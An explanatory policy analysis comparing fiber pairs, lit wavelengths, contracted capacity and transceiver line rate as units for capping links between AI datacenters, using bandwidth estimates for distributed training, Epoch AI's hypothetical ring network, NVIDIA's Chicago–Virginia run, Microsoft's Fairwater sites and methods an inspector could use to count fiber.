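# Choosing what to count in a cap on links between AI datacenters: fiber pairs, wavelengths, contracted capacity or transceiver line rate

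## What connects two AI datacenters and what a cap could count

A datacenter is a building or campus filled with computers. Developers train large AI models there by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and the chips must keep exchanging results throughout. This is easiest when all the chips are in one place, but some training runs are spread over several datacenters connected by optical fibers, which are thin strands of glass that carry data as light.

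Several proposals for governing AI would limit how much computing power a developer may gather in one cluster. Fast links between sites weaken such a limit, since two campuses of permitted size can train one model together. A regime that limits sites might therefore also cap the links between them, using one of four obvious units. It could count fiber pairs (two glass strands, normally one for each direction) or lit wavelengths (channels of light of a given color, many of which share one fiber). It could count contracted capacity, the bits per second a customer buys from a carrier, which is a company that sells fiber or transmission to others. It could also count the total line rate of the installed transceivers, the devices at each end of a link that convert electrical data to light and back. The choice of unit determines what an inspector checks and what a company can change without affecting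 its count.

No known law or published treaty draft caps long-haul links between datacenters, so the evidence on each unit has to come from related cases: real networks, supply contracts, devices on the market, old export controls and rules about chips.

### Why developers join sites, and what they spend on it

Developers split training runs across datacenters mainly because of electric power. *CrossPipe* (2025), a paper on scheduling these runs, cites a finding that several smaller facilities are more practical to build than one enormous one, and adds that a customer often cannot get a large block of chips in a single cloud region. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says the developers of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 used more than one datacenter for each model, at distances they have not published. It also says hyperscalers (companies that run very large datacenters, such as Microsoft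 or Google) could train over much longer distances by using the large stock of dark fiber in the United States, which is installed fiber with no transmission equipment attached.

Equipment sales suggest that construction of these links is well under way. *Optical Transport Market Grew to $16 Billion in 2025* (2026), a release from the market research firm Dell'Oro Group, reported that the whole market for long-distance optical equipment grew 10 percent in 2025, while direct purchases for datacenter interconnect (links between datacenters) grew nearly 40 percent. Dell'Oro's *Optical Transport Equipment Market Forecast to Grow 16 Percent in 2026* (2026) estimated interconnect growth of 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and expected the whole market to pass $18 billion for the year. Its *Optical Transport Equipment Market Grew 15 Percent Year-over-Year in 2Q 2026* (2026) put interconnect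 growth at 45 percent in the second quarter, when cloud providers accounted for 34 percent of all optical transport revenue. In the third quarter, according to TelecomTV's *What’s up with… Optical growth, Scaleway, du* (2026), Dell'Oro found that the whole market grew 24 percent from a year earlier and vendors' revenue from North American cloud providers grew 75 percent.

The 75 percent figure covers everything those cloud providers bought, so it does not exactly continue the interconnect series. Revenue also doesn't measure capacity, and much of the capacity isn't used for training. Dell'Oro Group's *IPoDWDM Market Forecast to Grow at 27 Percent CAGR* (2026) separates links between the "front ends" of datacenters, which carry ordinary cloud traffic, from "scale-across" links, which join the back ends of AI datacenters into one larger training facility. The firm called scale-across "the next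 big thing" in June 2026, so most of the growth up to then came from front-end links, which a cap on all links leaving a site would cover along with scale-across links.

A cap adopted now would also have to deal with a lot of equipment that buyers have already ordered. Demand exceeds supply, and TelecomTV quotes the firm's vice president, Jimmy Yu, as saying that major vendors are beginning to take orders for delivery in 2028.

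### How long the sites wait

In data parallelism, the simplest way to share a training run, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. After each batch, the sites exchange updates (one number for every parameter, or adjustable number, in the model), average them, and start the next batch from the same point. This exchange is called synchronization, and the chips must wait for it to finish before they start the next batch. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes how synchronization becomes the bottleneck over long, low-capacity links, leaving the chips idle.

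To a first approximation,

synchronization time ≈ bits to exchange ÷ bandwidth + travel time in the fiber.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate the bandwidth needed to share updates while training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from 2024. At two bytes per parameter, one set of updates is about 810 GB. They estimate that the chips finished a batch every 6.2 seconds, so sending one set per batch takes 131 GB/s in each direction, or a little over 1 Tbit/s. Their calculation is for groups of 128 chips, which they call pods, inside a datacenter. It also applies to two sites if each site first averages its own updates, because then only one set has to cross in each direction, however many chips each site has. A model with a trillion parameters and the same time per batch would need about two and a half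 times as much bandwidth.

The 810 GB are 6.5 trillion bits. A link of 10 Tbit/s moves them in about 0.65 seconds, a link of 1 Tbit/s in 6.5 seconds and a link of 100 Gbit/s in 65 seconds. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an exchange of about a minute would make the whole run take roughly ten times as long. Software can hide part of the delay by sending some updates while the chips are still calculating others. Where that works, a cap barely slows the run if it leaves enough bandwidth for the exchange to finish within the calculating time. Any cut in bandwidth below that level lengthens the run.

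Travel time is smaller but harder to remove. Light covers about 200,000 kilometers a second in glass, so travelling 1,000 kilometers takes 5 milliseconds one way, which is trivial compared with 6.5 seconds. But real systems break the exchange into many messages, some of which cannot start until others arrive, so the delays add up. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) simulates training on up to 8,192 chips across two datacenters between 0.3 and 1,000 kilometers apart. It reports that delay over tens to hundreds of kilometers can significantly reduce the useful work the chips do. The paper comes from Corning, which makes fiber, and it compares ordinary fiber with a hollow-core type in which light travels faster, so the company has an interest in the result. The physics is not in dispute, though, and it limits what a cap can do, because all four units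 restrict bandwidth and not distance.

Developers can also divide the model itself, with the early layers at one site and the late layers at the other. This is called pipeline parallelism, and *CrossPipe* and *GeoPipe* (2025) both adapt it to separate datacenters. The link then carries the intermediate result for each token (a word or piece of a word) and later a correction of the same size in the other direction. On Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama, with 16,384 two-byte values per token and about 2.6 million tokens a second, each direction carries roughly 0.7 Tbit/s. So for a model of this shape, the two methods need links of similar size.

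Developers can also reduce the number of bits that sites exchange, which is the most serious problem for a cap on links. Sites can train separately for many steps before they synchronize, and they can compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart cite one experiment that synchronized only once every 500 steps with little loss of performance, on a small model of 150 million parameters. A follow-up at 1.1 billion parameters, synchronizing every 125 steps, did slightly worse than the baseline. A separate compression method cut the data 117-fold, though this was shown for fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model) and not for training from scratch. Assuming a hundredfold saving from each, they calculate that sites would exchange 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or about 0.1 Gbit/s, one ten-thousandth of the original requirement. They call the adjustment rough and a large source of error, and those small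 experiments don't prove that a frontier model would train equally well this way. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* argues that a distributed run should stay as close to full synchronization as possible, which gives developers a reason to keep buying high-capacity links while they are free to. A cap would push them toward the methods that need the least bandwidth.

### One bit's route from site to site

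A bit sent from a chip in one datacenter to a chip in another first leaves its server through a network card. It then passes through switches, which direct traffic inside the building, to a router or switch at the edge of the campus. All of this happens inside the site boundary, the line at which a rule would start counting outside links.

At the edge of the datacenter, data enters a transceiver, which adds extra bits that let the far end correct errors and sends the whole stream as laser light on one wavelength. The transceiver's line rate counts all the bits it sends per second, and its net rate counts only the user's data. Some transceivers sit on cards in separate equipment shelves (transponders), but Dell'Oro Group forecasts that most of the pluggable modules known as ZR and ZR+ will go directly into routers and switches. An inspector enforcing a cap on transceivers would therefore have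 to check both places.

A multiplexer then merges the light from many transceivers onto one fiber. Each color remains a separate channel, and a cap on lit wavelengths would count the channels carrying data at this point. The combined light leaves on one strand of a fiber pair, and traffic from the other site arrives on the second strand. Fiber pairs are the easiest thing to see on the route because the cable has to cross the site boundary and its strands end on a panel. Amplifiers every 80 kilometers or so restore the strength of all the colors at once. They don't convert the light into electrical data or change the number of wavelengths, but their design limits the range of colors the fiber can usefully carry. At the far end, a multiplexer working in reverse separates the colors, a second transceiver recovers the bit, and switches deliver it.

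Contracted capacity is defined in an agreement, not at a physical point on this route. The carrier may provide it using fiber, wavelengths and transceivers that the customer never sees.

The physical quantities fit together in one identity:

capacity per direction = fiber pairs × wavelengths per pair × net rate per wavelength.

One fiber pair with 64 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s each carries 25.6 Tbit/s in each direction. If the wavelengths run at different rates, the capacity is the sum of those rates. A rule that fixes only the number of pairs, the wavelengths per pair or the rate per wavelength leaves the other two free to grow, within physical limits. Those limits also link the factors, because a faster signal generally takes up a wider band of the spectrum. An operator might therefore replace the 64 wavelengths with 32 of 800 Gbit/s each, which would halve the wavelength count but keep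 capacity at 25.6 Tbit/s. The rule also needs the words "per direction", since a company that counts one direction and an inspector who counts both will differ by a factor of two.

| What a rule could ask about | Quantity | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| What the site could use | Fiber pairs | Cable entries at the site boundary |
| What the operator has switched on | Lit wavelengths | Multiplexers and the line itself |
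| What the customer has bought | Contracted capacity | Agreements with carriers |
| What the equipment can do | Total line rate of transceivers | Routers, switches and transponder shelves |
| What flows | Traffic | Counters in the network equipment |

These figures can differ widely on a single link. A company might lease eight dark fiber pairs, light one of them with ten wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s each, and send 1 Tbit/s on an average day. Its working capacity would be 4 Tbit/s, but it could reach about 205 Tbit/s by installing the equipment described above on every pair. Its contracted capacity in bits per second would be zero, because the lease covers fiber rather than bandwidth.

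### Three tests and a question of size

The first requirement is that an inspector can measure the quantity, preferably without reading the company's data or relying on its word, and that two inspectors would get the same figure. Fiber strands on a panel meet this requirement well. Wavelengths meet it less well because an operator can switch one on after the visit. How much an inspector can learn from a contract depends on its wording and on the inspector's access to it.

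The next test is how easily a company can comply with the cap and still train across separate sites as if they were one, which the cap is meant to prevent. A quick check is to hold the regulated factor in the identity fixed and see how much the others can change. Low-communication training requires no change to the link, so it weakens a cap in any unit. That makes it a better reason to lower the limit, or to doubt link caps in general, than to reject a particular unit.

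A unit should also fit how companies buy and build links. Lightwave's *DCI pushes optical demand to grow 16% in 2026* (2026) reports that hyperscalers entering new markets get either dark fiber or managed circuits, such as wavelengths, from service providers. Dell'Oro Group estimates that cloud providers' direct purchases of equipment, including transponders, ZR modules and the line systems that carry their light, grew around 50 percent in 2025. Counting only carriers' circuits would miss companies that light leased dark fiber with their own equipment, while counting only a company's own transceivers would miss the finished circuits it rents.

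The unit must also be small enough to express the limit the drafter intends. Synchronous training of Llama 3.1 405B across two sites takes about 1 Tbit/s. One fiber pair in the example above carries about 24 times that, so even a cap of one pair is far too high to prevent such training. Wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s are small enough, because two carry less than the training needs and three carry enough. But if the drafter wants to stop the low-communication version at 0.1 Gbit/s, even one such wavelength is almost 4,000 times too much, and only a limit written in bits per second will work.

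### What existing proposals count

Proposals for international agreements on AI mostly count computation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) surveyed eight of them for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four set numerical thresholds, which limit a training run to between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and some proposals also limit cluster speed, in operations per second. One starts monitoring at clusters equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Five of the eight include some restriction on bandwidth or delay, which Koopmanschap and Barten class as a hardware control. Their survey gives no threshold in fiber pairs, wavelengths, contracted capacity or line rate.

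Papers that work out a bandwidth limit apply it inside a datacenter. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "fixed set" approach that would cap either the bandwidth between chips or the number of chips that can communicate during a training run. They prefer FLOP as the main trigger for a pause because they consider interconnect bandwidth too complex and variable to give a clear and consistent threshold. They also doubt that the approach will last, citing work at Google DeepMind that trained models over about a hundredth of the bandwidth with comparable results. They advise using such caps only together with measures that track or limit total computation.

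Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, a limit of 1 Mbit/s in each direction between pods of 128 chips. A pod that answers users' text queries needs about 85 kB/s for incoming text, while a pod in synchronous training needs 131 GB/s, about 1.5 million times as much, so a limit between the two can permit text queries while crippling synchronous training. Loading the Llama model through a 1 Mbit/s connection would take some 75 days, so they would allow periodic bursts of high bandwidth, for example once every 48 hours.

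The gap holds only partly at the boundary of a whole site. A datacenter with 100,000 chips holds about 780 such pods, and at the same rate their incoming text adds up to roughly 0.5 Gbit/s. Synchronous training with another site still needs about 2,000 times more, so a cap on links could separate the two. But the low-communication version needs only 0.1 Gbit/s, which is less than the text. A real site also carries much other traffic, including images, video, training data, backups and copies of models. A limit that works between pods therefore can't simply be applied to the fiber outside the site, and there is little precedent for setting one there. The nearest is a draft treaty that uses a threshold of 25 Gbit/s to define which chips form one cluster.

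## One planned ten-gigawatt network counted in four units

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training network in enough detail to count it in all four units. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, asked whether a developer could train one model with 10 GW of power by joining many smaller sites. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a datacenter beside each one. A ring of fiber 4,800 kilometers long joins the sites, with one link from each site to the next on either side. The average link is about 209 kilometers.

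Epoch doubts that these plants could spare that much power. It also expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get them, and to spread a training run over many sites mainly at scales above 10 GW.

### From the size of the model to 6 Pbit/s

The 23 sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. Epoch imagines them training a 72-trillion-parameter model on 2,000 trillion tokens over 100 days. The sites use data parallelism, so they must synchronize after every batch. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes about 1.8 million batches, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch allows synchronization to lengthen the run by at most 5 percent, or about 250 milliseconds per batch.

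To synchronize, the sites pass partial sums around the ring in both directions at once. Each link ends up carrying roughly one full set of updates each way. With 16 bits per parameter and a link of 6 Pbit/s in each direction, the arithmetic is:

72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 Pbit

1.15 Pbit ÷ 6 Pbit/s ≈ 0.19 seconds

0.19 seconds + 0.024 seconds of travel ≈ 0.22 seconds

The signal travels 4,800 kilometers at 5 microseconds per kilometer, which takes 24 milliseconds. The equipment at each of the 23 sites adds about 28 microseconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds in total, which is negligible. Epoch also assumes the worst case, in which the chips do no useful work during the exchange.

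The 6 Pbit/s figure depends heavily on model size. Epoch's model uses only 4 trillion parameters for any one token, but the links have to carry updates for all 72 trillion. The largest model whose training details Epoch knew was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters. Exchanging its updates in the same time would take about 167 Tbit/s, one thirty-sixth as much.

The batch size is a shakier assumption. Epoch extrapolated it from research on how the largest useful batch grows with the amount of training data. Its figure is about 17 times the largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was 63 million tokens. At DeepSeek's batch size, the sites would have only 0.27 seconds per batch. Five percent of that is 14 milliseconds, less than light takes to travel round the ring, so no amount of bandwidth would meet Epoch's target. DeepSeek trained on far less data, and larger batches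 may well work for a larger run. A developer who can use them has more time to overlap each exchange with computation, so a given cap on links slows training less.

### One link in each unit

Epoch assumes that each fiber pair carries 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s, for a total of 51.2 Tbit/s in each direction. A 6 Pbit/s link then needs 118 pairs, which Epoch rounds to about 120. It also needs 7,500 wavelengths, with 7,500 transceivers at each end.

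These assumptions match what manufacturers now offer. *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks* (Xenos, 2026) gives the same 64 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s for what it describes as a real AI interconnect with hundreds of fiber pairs. Xenos works in marketing at Ciena, which sells equipment for such links and has an interest in large numbers. That interconnect uses both the C and L bands, two neighboring ranges of infrared light, so a line with amplifiers for only one band would carry much less. A Cisco data sheet, updated in July 2026, lists modules that send one 800 Gbit/s wavelength more than 1,000 kilometers over amplified fiber, well beyond the average link in Epoch's ring. Ciena's *What is multi-rail* puts the largest connections between AI sites at tens of Pbit/s, so even 6 Pbit/s is not extravagant by the industry's current standards.

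Contracted capacity could be zero. Epoch assumes that companies lay dedicated fiber for training, and a company that owns its fiber and transceivers doesn't buy capacity from a carrier. This is common among the companies a cap would most concern. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, report that hyperscalers prefer to build their own networks and deal directly with equipment vendors and construction firms. If the same company instead rented finished wavelengths for an identical training run, its contracts would add up to 6 Pbit/s for each link.

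The counts also depend on where the rule applies. Each site in the ring has two links, and the whole ring has 23.

| Unit | One link | One site | Whole ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber pairs | 118 | 236 | 2,714 |
| Lit wavelengths | 7,500 | 15,000 | 172,500 |
| Contracted capacity, if the owner builds everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transceivers | 15,000 (both ends) | 15,000 | 345,000 |
| Total rate of those transceivers | 12 Pbit/s | 12 Pbit/s | 276 Pbit/s |

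The last row uses net rates, so the total line rate would be higher. It also lists a 6 Pbit/s link as 12 Pbit/s because it includes the transceivers at both ends. A drafter who copies a bandwidth figure into a transceiver rule without saying whether to count one end or both would be wrong by a factor of two.

An inspector would also have to separate these transceivers from the ones that serve the inside of the building. On Epoch's figures, the servers' network ports at the smallest site, which has 300 MW, total about 44 Pbit/s, while the two outside links use 12 Pbit/s. A count of every optical device on the premises would therefore consist mostly of equipment that never sends data outside the site. The outside links alone need many devices, about 15,000 per site on Epoch's figures. Cisco says in a blog post that a network joining AI datacenters needs between 12,000 and 32,000 ports, so Epoch's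 figure is near the bottom of that range.

### A limit of 10 Tbit/s

Suppose a regime is meant to limit each link to 10 Tbit/s in each direction. The limit needs no conversion if the cap is set in bits per second. If the cap counts 800 Gbit/s wavelengths, the limit becomes 12 wavelengths, which carry 9.6 Tbit/s. The limit is about a fifth of one fiber pair's capacity, so a cap counted in whole pairs cannot match it.

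The drafter could round down to zero pairs, which would leave the site with no fiber connection, or up to one, which would allow five times the intended capacity. The drafter could also allow one pair with no more than 12 wavelengths, but that is a wavelength cap with a limit on pairs added.

One pair per link would certainly hurt Epoch's run. The exchange would take 22.5 seconds instead of 0.19, and the 100 days would become about 19 months if the chips waited each time. At 10 Tbit/s the exchange would take 115 seconds and the run nearly seven years. (Training that synchronizes less often would escape most of this delay. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* considers training even over ordinary internet connections technically feasible at frontier scale, though it doubts that decentralized developers will gather enough chips this decade.)

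But 72 trillion parameters is an extreme case. For a model with one trillion, the updates come to 16 trillion bits, which a single fiber pair moves in about 0.3 seconds. If each batch takes 5 seconds, that adds about 6 percent to the training time, or nothing if the software can run the exchange during computation. A company could obey a one-pair cap and train such a model across two sites almost as fast as if all the chips were at one.

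The 10 Tbit/s limit is not very strict for this model either. The exchange would take 1.6 seconds and lengthen the run by about a third at worst. To make the exchange last 20 seconds, four times as long as the calculation, the drafter would have to lower the limit to 800 Gbit/s, or one wavelength.

Simulations in *CrossPipe* suggest that even one wavelength may be a generous limit. They model training Llama 3 405B across datacenters. Varying the delay from 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, but varying the bandwidth over a wide range made a large one. At 4 GB/s, or 32 Gbit/s, pipeline parallelism was up to 3.05 times faster than data parallelism. The gap became negligible beyond 1,024 GB/s, or about 8 Tbit/s. At 64 GB/s, or 512 Gbit/s, pipeline parallelism took only 1.3 times as long as training in a single ideal datacenter. That bandwidth is less than one of Epoch's wavelengths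 and a hundredth of one of its fiber pairs. For a model of this size, the bandwidths that affect whether two sites can train together effectively are all within about a sixth of a fiber pair's capacity.

The conversions between units depend on the equipment. Xenos lists two other ways to fill a fiber pair, with 128 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s or, using a more powerful transponder for metropolitan distances, 48 wavelengths of 1.6 Tbit/s. The first row below is the previous section's example of 64 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s.

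| Wavelengths on one pair | Capacity of the pair | Pairs for 6 Pbit/s | Wavelengths for 6 Pbit/s | Whole wavelengths within 10 Tbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 400 Gbit/s | 25.6 Tbit/s | 235 | 15,000 | 25 |
| 128 × 400 Gbit/s | 51.2 Tbit/s | 118 | 15,000 | 25 |
| 64 × 800 Gbit/s | 51.2 Tbit/s | 118 | 7,500 | 12 |
| 48 × 1.6 Tbit/s | 76.8 Tbit/s | 79 | 3,750 | 6 |

A cap of 12 wavelengths written for 800 Gbit/s devices would permit 19.2 Tbit/s instead of 9.6 Tbit/s once the operator bought the 1.6 Tbit/s version. A cap on the number of devices may become outdated even sooner. Xenos describes a planned transponder that lights a whole fiber at 51.2 Tbit/s, as much as 64 separate 800 Gbit/s transceivers carry. If the operator replaced those 64 transceivers with one such transponder, the sum of the device rates would stay the same.

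Ciena says operators used to add capacity one wavelength at a time, but for the largest AI links they increasingly add a completely filled fiber pair at a time. A cap counted in pairs would therefore suit the way companies plan links of several Pbit/s, and it could be set at, say, 20 pairs, or about 1 Pbit/s. It doesn't work if the drafter wants a limit low enough to slow a model of one trillion parameters.

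### NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Virginia

Epoch's network has not been built, but NVIDIA has trained a large model across a comparable distance. It used 3,072 of its chips to train Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters, first with all the chips in one datacenter and then with half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. Messages between the two sites took 21 milliseconds for the round trip.

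The two sites together reached over 96 percent of the single-site speed. Training used 49 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic, down from 51 percent. NVIDIA's software combined the updates within each site, then sent them across in pieces while the chips were still calculating. The loss was smaller than one might have expected from Corning's simulations.

NVIDIA did not publish the bandwidth between the sites, which is what a cap would restrict. At 16 bits per parameter, a set of updates for the model is 5.4 trillion bits, which would take about half a second to send at 10 Tbit/s and 7 seconds on a single 800 Gbit/s wavelength. The software could overlap some of that time with computation, but the amount depends on the time per batch, which NVIDIA did not give either. A frontier run would also have many more chips at each site. For a given model and batch, the extra chips would finish the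 calculation sooner, leaving the link less time to deliver the updates. The test is good evidence that a distance of 1,000 kilometers is not a major obstacle, but much weaker evidence about the bandwidth a frontier developer would need.

### What the network would cost

Epoch estimates that its network would cost $410 million. About $290 million of this is for fiber, and most of that goes to digging. Underground installation costs about $53,000 per kilometer, compared with about $6,700 per kilometer for the glass and casing for all the pairs. The other $120 million buys about 240 switches for each site, at around $20,000 apiece. The network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the datacenters, which is about $90 billion before another $150 billion for server racks.

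The estimate leaves out the long-haul transceivers that would plug into those switches. *800G coherent pluggable shipments to exceed 1B revenue in 2026* (2025), from the market research firm Cignal AI, forecasts revenue of more than $1 billion from more than 200,000 such modules, which implies roughly $5,000 each. At that price, the 345,000 modules in Epoch's ring would cost about $1.7 billion, four times Epoch's figure for the entire network.

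Epoch says it also excludes amplifiers, which it puts at $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or at most $4.8 million in total. That looks much too low. With amplifiers every 80 kilometers, the ring has about 60 amplifier sites, so the estimate allows $40,000 to $80,000 for each. But Ciena notes that every fiber pair has its own amplification, and Xenos says an equipment hut can hold 16 pairs with today's designs, so 118 pairs would fill eight huts at every site. If Epoch's price applies to each pair, the amplifiers would cost between $280 million and $570 million. Newer equipment that fits 128 pairs into a single rack would need fewer huts, but each pair would still need amplifying.

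With both items included, the network would cost roughly $2.5 billion, or nearly 3 percent of the cost of building the datacenters. Epoch's "less than 1 percent" is therefore too low, but its broader conclusion holds, since no developer spending $240 billion on buildings and racks would give up the project over another 1 percent of that total. Supply might be a bigger problem than price. The ring would need far more 800 Gbit/s modules than the 200,000 that Cignal AI forecast worldwide for 2026. Cignal AI's *Coherent pluggable revenue approaches 2 billion in 2025* (2026) put worldwide sales of all such long-distance modules directly to network operators at $1.8 billion in 2025, about what the developer would spend on modules for this one network.

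At these prices, a builder has much more reason to install spare fiber pairs than spare transceivers. Filling one more pair on an average link in the ring takes 128 transceivers, which cost about $640,000 at the rough price above, while the glass for that pair costs about $12,000 once the trench is open. Patel and colleagues estimate that laying 1,000 pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200. Epoch bases its prices on a cable with 144 pairs, of which the run uses 118. With the right equipment, the 26 idle pairs could carry 1.3 Pbit/s, about 130 times the 10 Tbit/s limit. According to Nokia, another equipment maker, 288 pairs were common in new construction, and builds with as many as 3,456 are becoming more frequent. With Epoch's wavelengths on every pair, a 3,456-pair route could carry about 177 Pbit/s.

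## Counting fiber pairs on Microsoft's network between Wisconsin and Atlanta

Microsoft describes its AI WAN (wide area network) as a way to train a single AI model at several sites. The network joins a family of datacenters called Fairwater, the first two of which are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart.

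Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company spread the work over distant sites because of where land and power were available, and that the network lets the sites be used together for training in nearly real time. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* that the company wants to combine the sites for large training jobs but will also use them to generate data and run finished models.

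Some of the fiber is new, and some Microsoft acquired years ago and has repurposed. An older Microsoft post describes investments in dark fiber on city, long-distance and undersea routes. The carrier Lumen also supports Microsoft's links between datacenters, according to RTTNews' *Lumen Expand Collaboration With Microsoft For Enterprise AI Networking* (2026). Microsoft has not said how much of the Wisconsin–Atlanta route is new.

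The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported on June 23 that Microsoft had finished its first datacenter in Wisconsin. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* reports that it is running and connected to the Georgia site. More buildings will share the network. ServerNews' *Глава Microsoft пообещал досрочно ввести в эксплуатацию самый мощный в мире ИИ* reported that Microsoft received permission in January 2026 for 15 more on the Wisconsin campus, and a second Fairwater was already under construction near Atlanta in late 2025.

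Neither the number of fiber pairs between the two sites nor the capacity of the link is public. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) gives an outside estimate that Microsoft planned for the network to run at over 300 Tbit/s and to be able to grow beyond 10 Pbit/s. If those figures describe a single link, and each pair carries 51.2 Tbit/s as in Epoch AI's example, Microsoft would need about 6 pairs at first and 196 later.

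### What 120,000 miles of fiber means

Microsoft says it deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, which increased its overall mileage by more than 25 percent in one year. This is the one figure it has published that looks like a measure of the network's size. Converge Digest took it to mean that the network spans over 120,000 miles, almost five times the Earth's circumference.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* words the figure more carefully, as "over 120,000 new fiber miles across the US last year". This is a national total, and a fiber mile, in the industry's usual sense, is one mile of one strand. A route mile is a mile of the path the cable follows, however many strands it contains. Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*, reports that the carrier Zayo has 32 million fiber miles on 224,000 route miles, an average of about 143 strands per route. Zayo's construction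 over the past 18 months covered a little more than 15,000 route miles, so Microsoft is very unlikely to have added 120,000 route miles in a year.

Suppose, though, that Microsoft had put all of its new fiber on one direct route between Wisconsin and Atlanta:

120,000 fiber miles ÷ 700 miles ≈ 171 strands ≈ 85 pairs

This is a ceiling based on the published figure, and the route's true share is surely much smaller. Cables follow roads and railways, so the real route is longer than 700 miles. At 900 miles, the same fiber would make only 66 pairs. If Microsoft had instead spread it evenly over 10,000 miles of routes, each route would have gained 6 pairs. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any older fiber on the route that the figure doesn't include, and anything Microsoft has added since. Microsoft also doesn't define a fiber mile in these announcements. If it counts one mile of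 a fiber pair as one fiber mile, the ceiling doubles to 171 pairs.

A comparison with Microsoft's total capacity also suggests that most of the fiber is elsewhere or unlit. If 85 pairs were filled as in Epoch's example, they would carry almost 4.4 Pbit/s. Microsoft's *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability* puts the capacity of the company's worldwide wide area network at "more than 4" Pbit/s. If that total includes the AI network, a single route can hardly account for all of it.

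Other published lengths are no more helpful. The same Microsoft post puts the company's fiber at more than 500,000 miles, while a 2025 conference talk reported by Converge Digest put it at 275,000. Adding 120,000 to the lower number doesn't produce the higher one, so the two probably count different things. InfoCity's *Microsoft запустил Fairwater* (2026) puts the fiber inside the Wisconsin site's buildings at about 180,000 kilometers, or 112,000 miles, which is nearly as much as Microsoft's national figure. A cap on outside links would cover none of it. A drafter using fiber as the unit has to count strands at a particular place, because length depends mostly on how far apart the endpoints are.

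### How an inspector would count the pairs

An inspector could start with route permits. A builder who wants to dig along a highway or railway needs permission from whoever controls the land, and the paperwork shows the route and the approximate date of construction. It may also show how many ducts, or empty tubes for cable, the builder laid. It often doesn't give the number of strands, and a company that pulls a new cable through an old duct may not have to dig. Permits are most useful for finding a route that a company has failed to declare.

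Cable records are more exact. A cable's owner records how many strands it contains, where crews have joined them and who uses each one. An inspector can check the number of strands against the cable's jacket, where manufacturers normally print it. Checking who uses each strand is harder, because that record may be out of date after repairs and, on a carrier's cable, includes confidential information about other customers.

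Inspectors could next check the joints where crews splice lengths of cable together. Cable comes on reels of several kilometers, so a 1,100-kilometer route has perhaps two hundred joints. An inspector who opens one can see which strands continue and which branch off toward another building. This could reveal a hidden connection, but opening a joint takes a skilled crew and risks disturbing live traffic, so inspectors could realistically open only a sample.

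It is simplest to count fiber pairs at the patch panel, where strands from outside end in rows of connectors. Inspectors can't tell from the panel where the strands lead. Unless they trace every cable that enters the site, they will also miss strands that a crew has left coiled in an underground vault outside the building, ready to splice in later.

Optical tests can fill some of these gaps. A reflectometer sends a pulse of light into a strand and times the faint reflections, which gives the distance to each joint and to the end of the glass. If the records describe an 80-kilometer section and the reflections stop after 12 kilometers, something is wrong with the records or the strand. The test normally can't see past an amplifier, so the inspector would have to repeat it on each section of the route. Another instrument detects whether there is light in a strand, but amplifiers emit some light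 of their own, so light doesn't prove that the strand is carrying data. Neither instrument measures how much data the strand carries.

The amplifier sites may be the best place to check a long route. With a site every 80 kilometers, the Wisconsin–Atlanta route would have about 13. A fiber pair can carry traffic the whole way only if the operator has installed amplifiers for it at every site, so an inspector can visit two or three without warning and compare the number of amplified pairs with the company's declaration. This doesn't work for neighboring campuses, which are too close together to need amplifiers.

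A rule would also need to define a pair precisely, because some equipment sends both directions of traffic through a single strand, and some newer fiber has several light-carrying cores in one strand. A drafter could cover both cases by counting cores and treating every two as a pair.

### The cost of digging and the spare pairs

Most long cables contain many more strands than their first users need. At Epoch's prices, a new trench along this route would cost about $60 million, while each pair in a 144-pair cable would cost only about $50,000. Digging again to add one missing pair would cost more than a thousand times as much as including it in the original cable.

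Spare pairs make it hard to decide which pairs a cap should count. Suppose a company has rights to 48 pairs in a carrier's 288-pair cable. It has installed amplifiers for 12 of them and sends data over 6.

| What the rule counts | Pairs | What the company must do to add more |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the cable | 288 | Lay another cable |
| Pairs the company controls | 48 | Obtain more from the carrier |
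| Pairs with amplifiers along the whole route | 12 | Install equipment at about 13 sites |
| Pairs carrying data | 6 | Switch on a pair that is ready |

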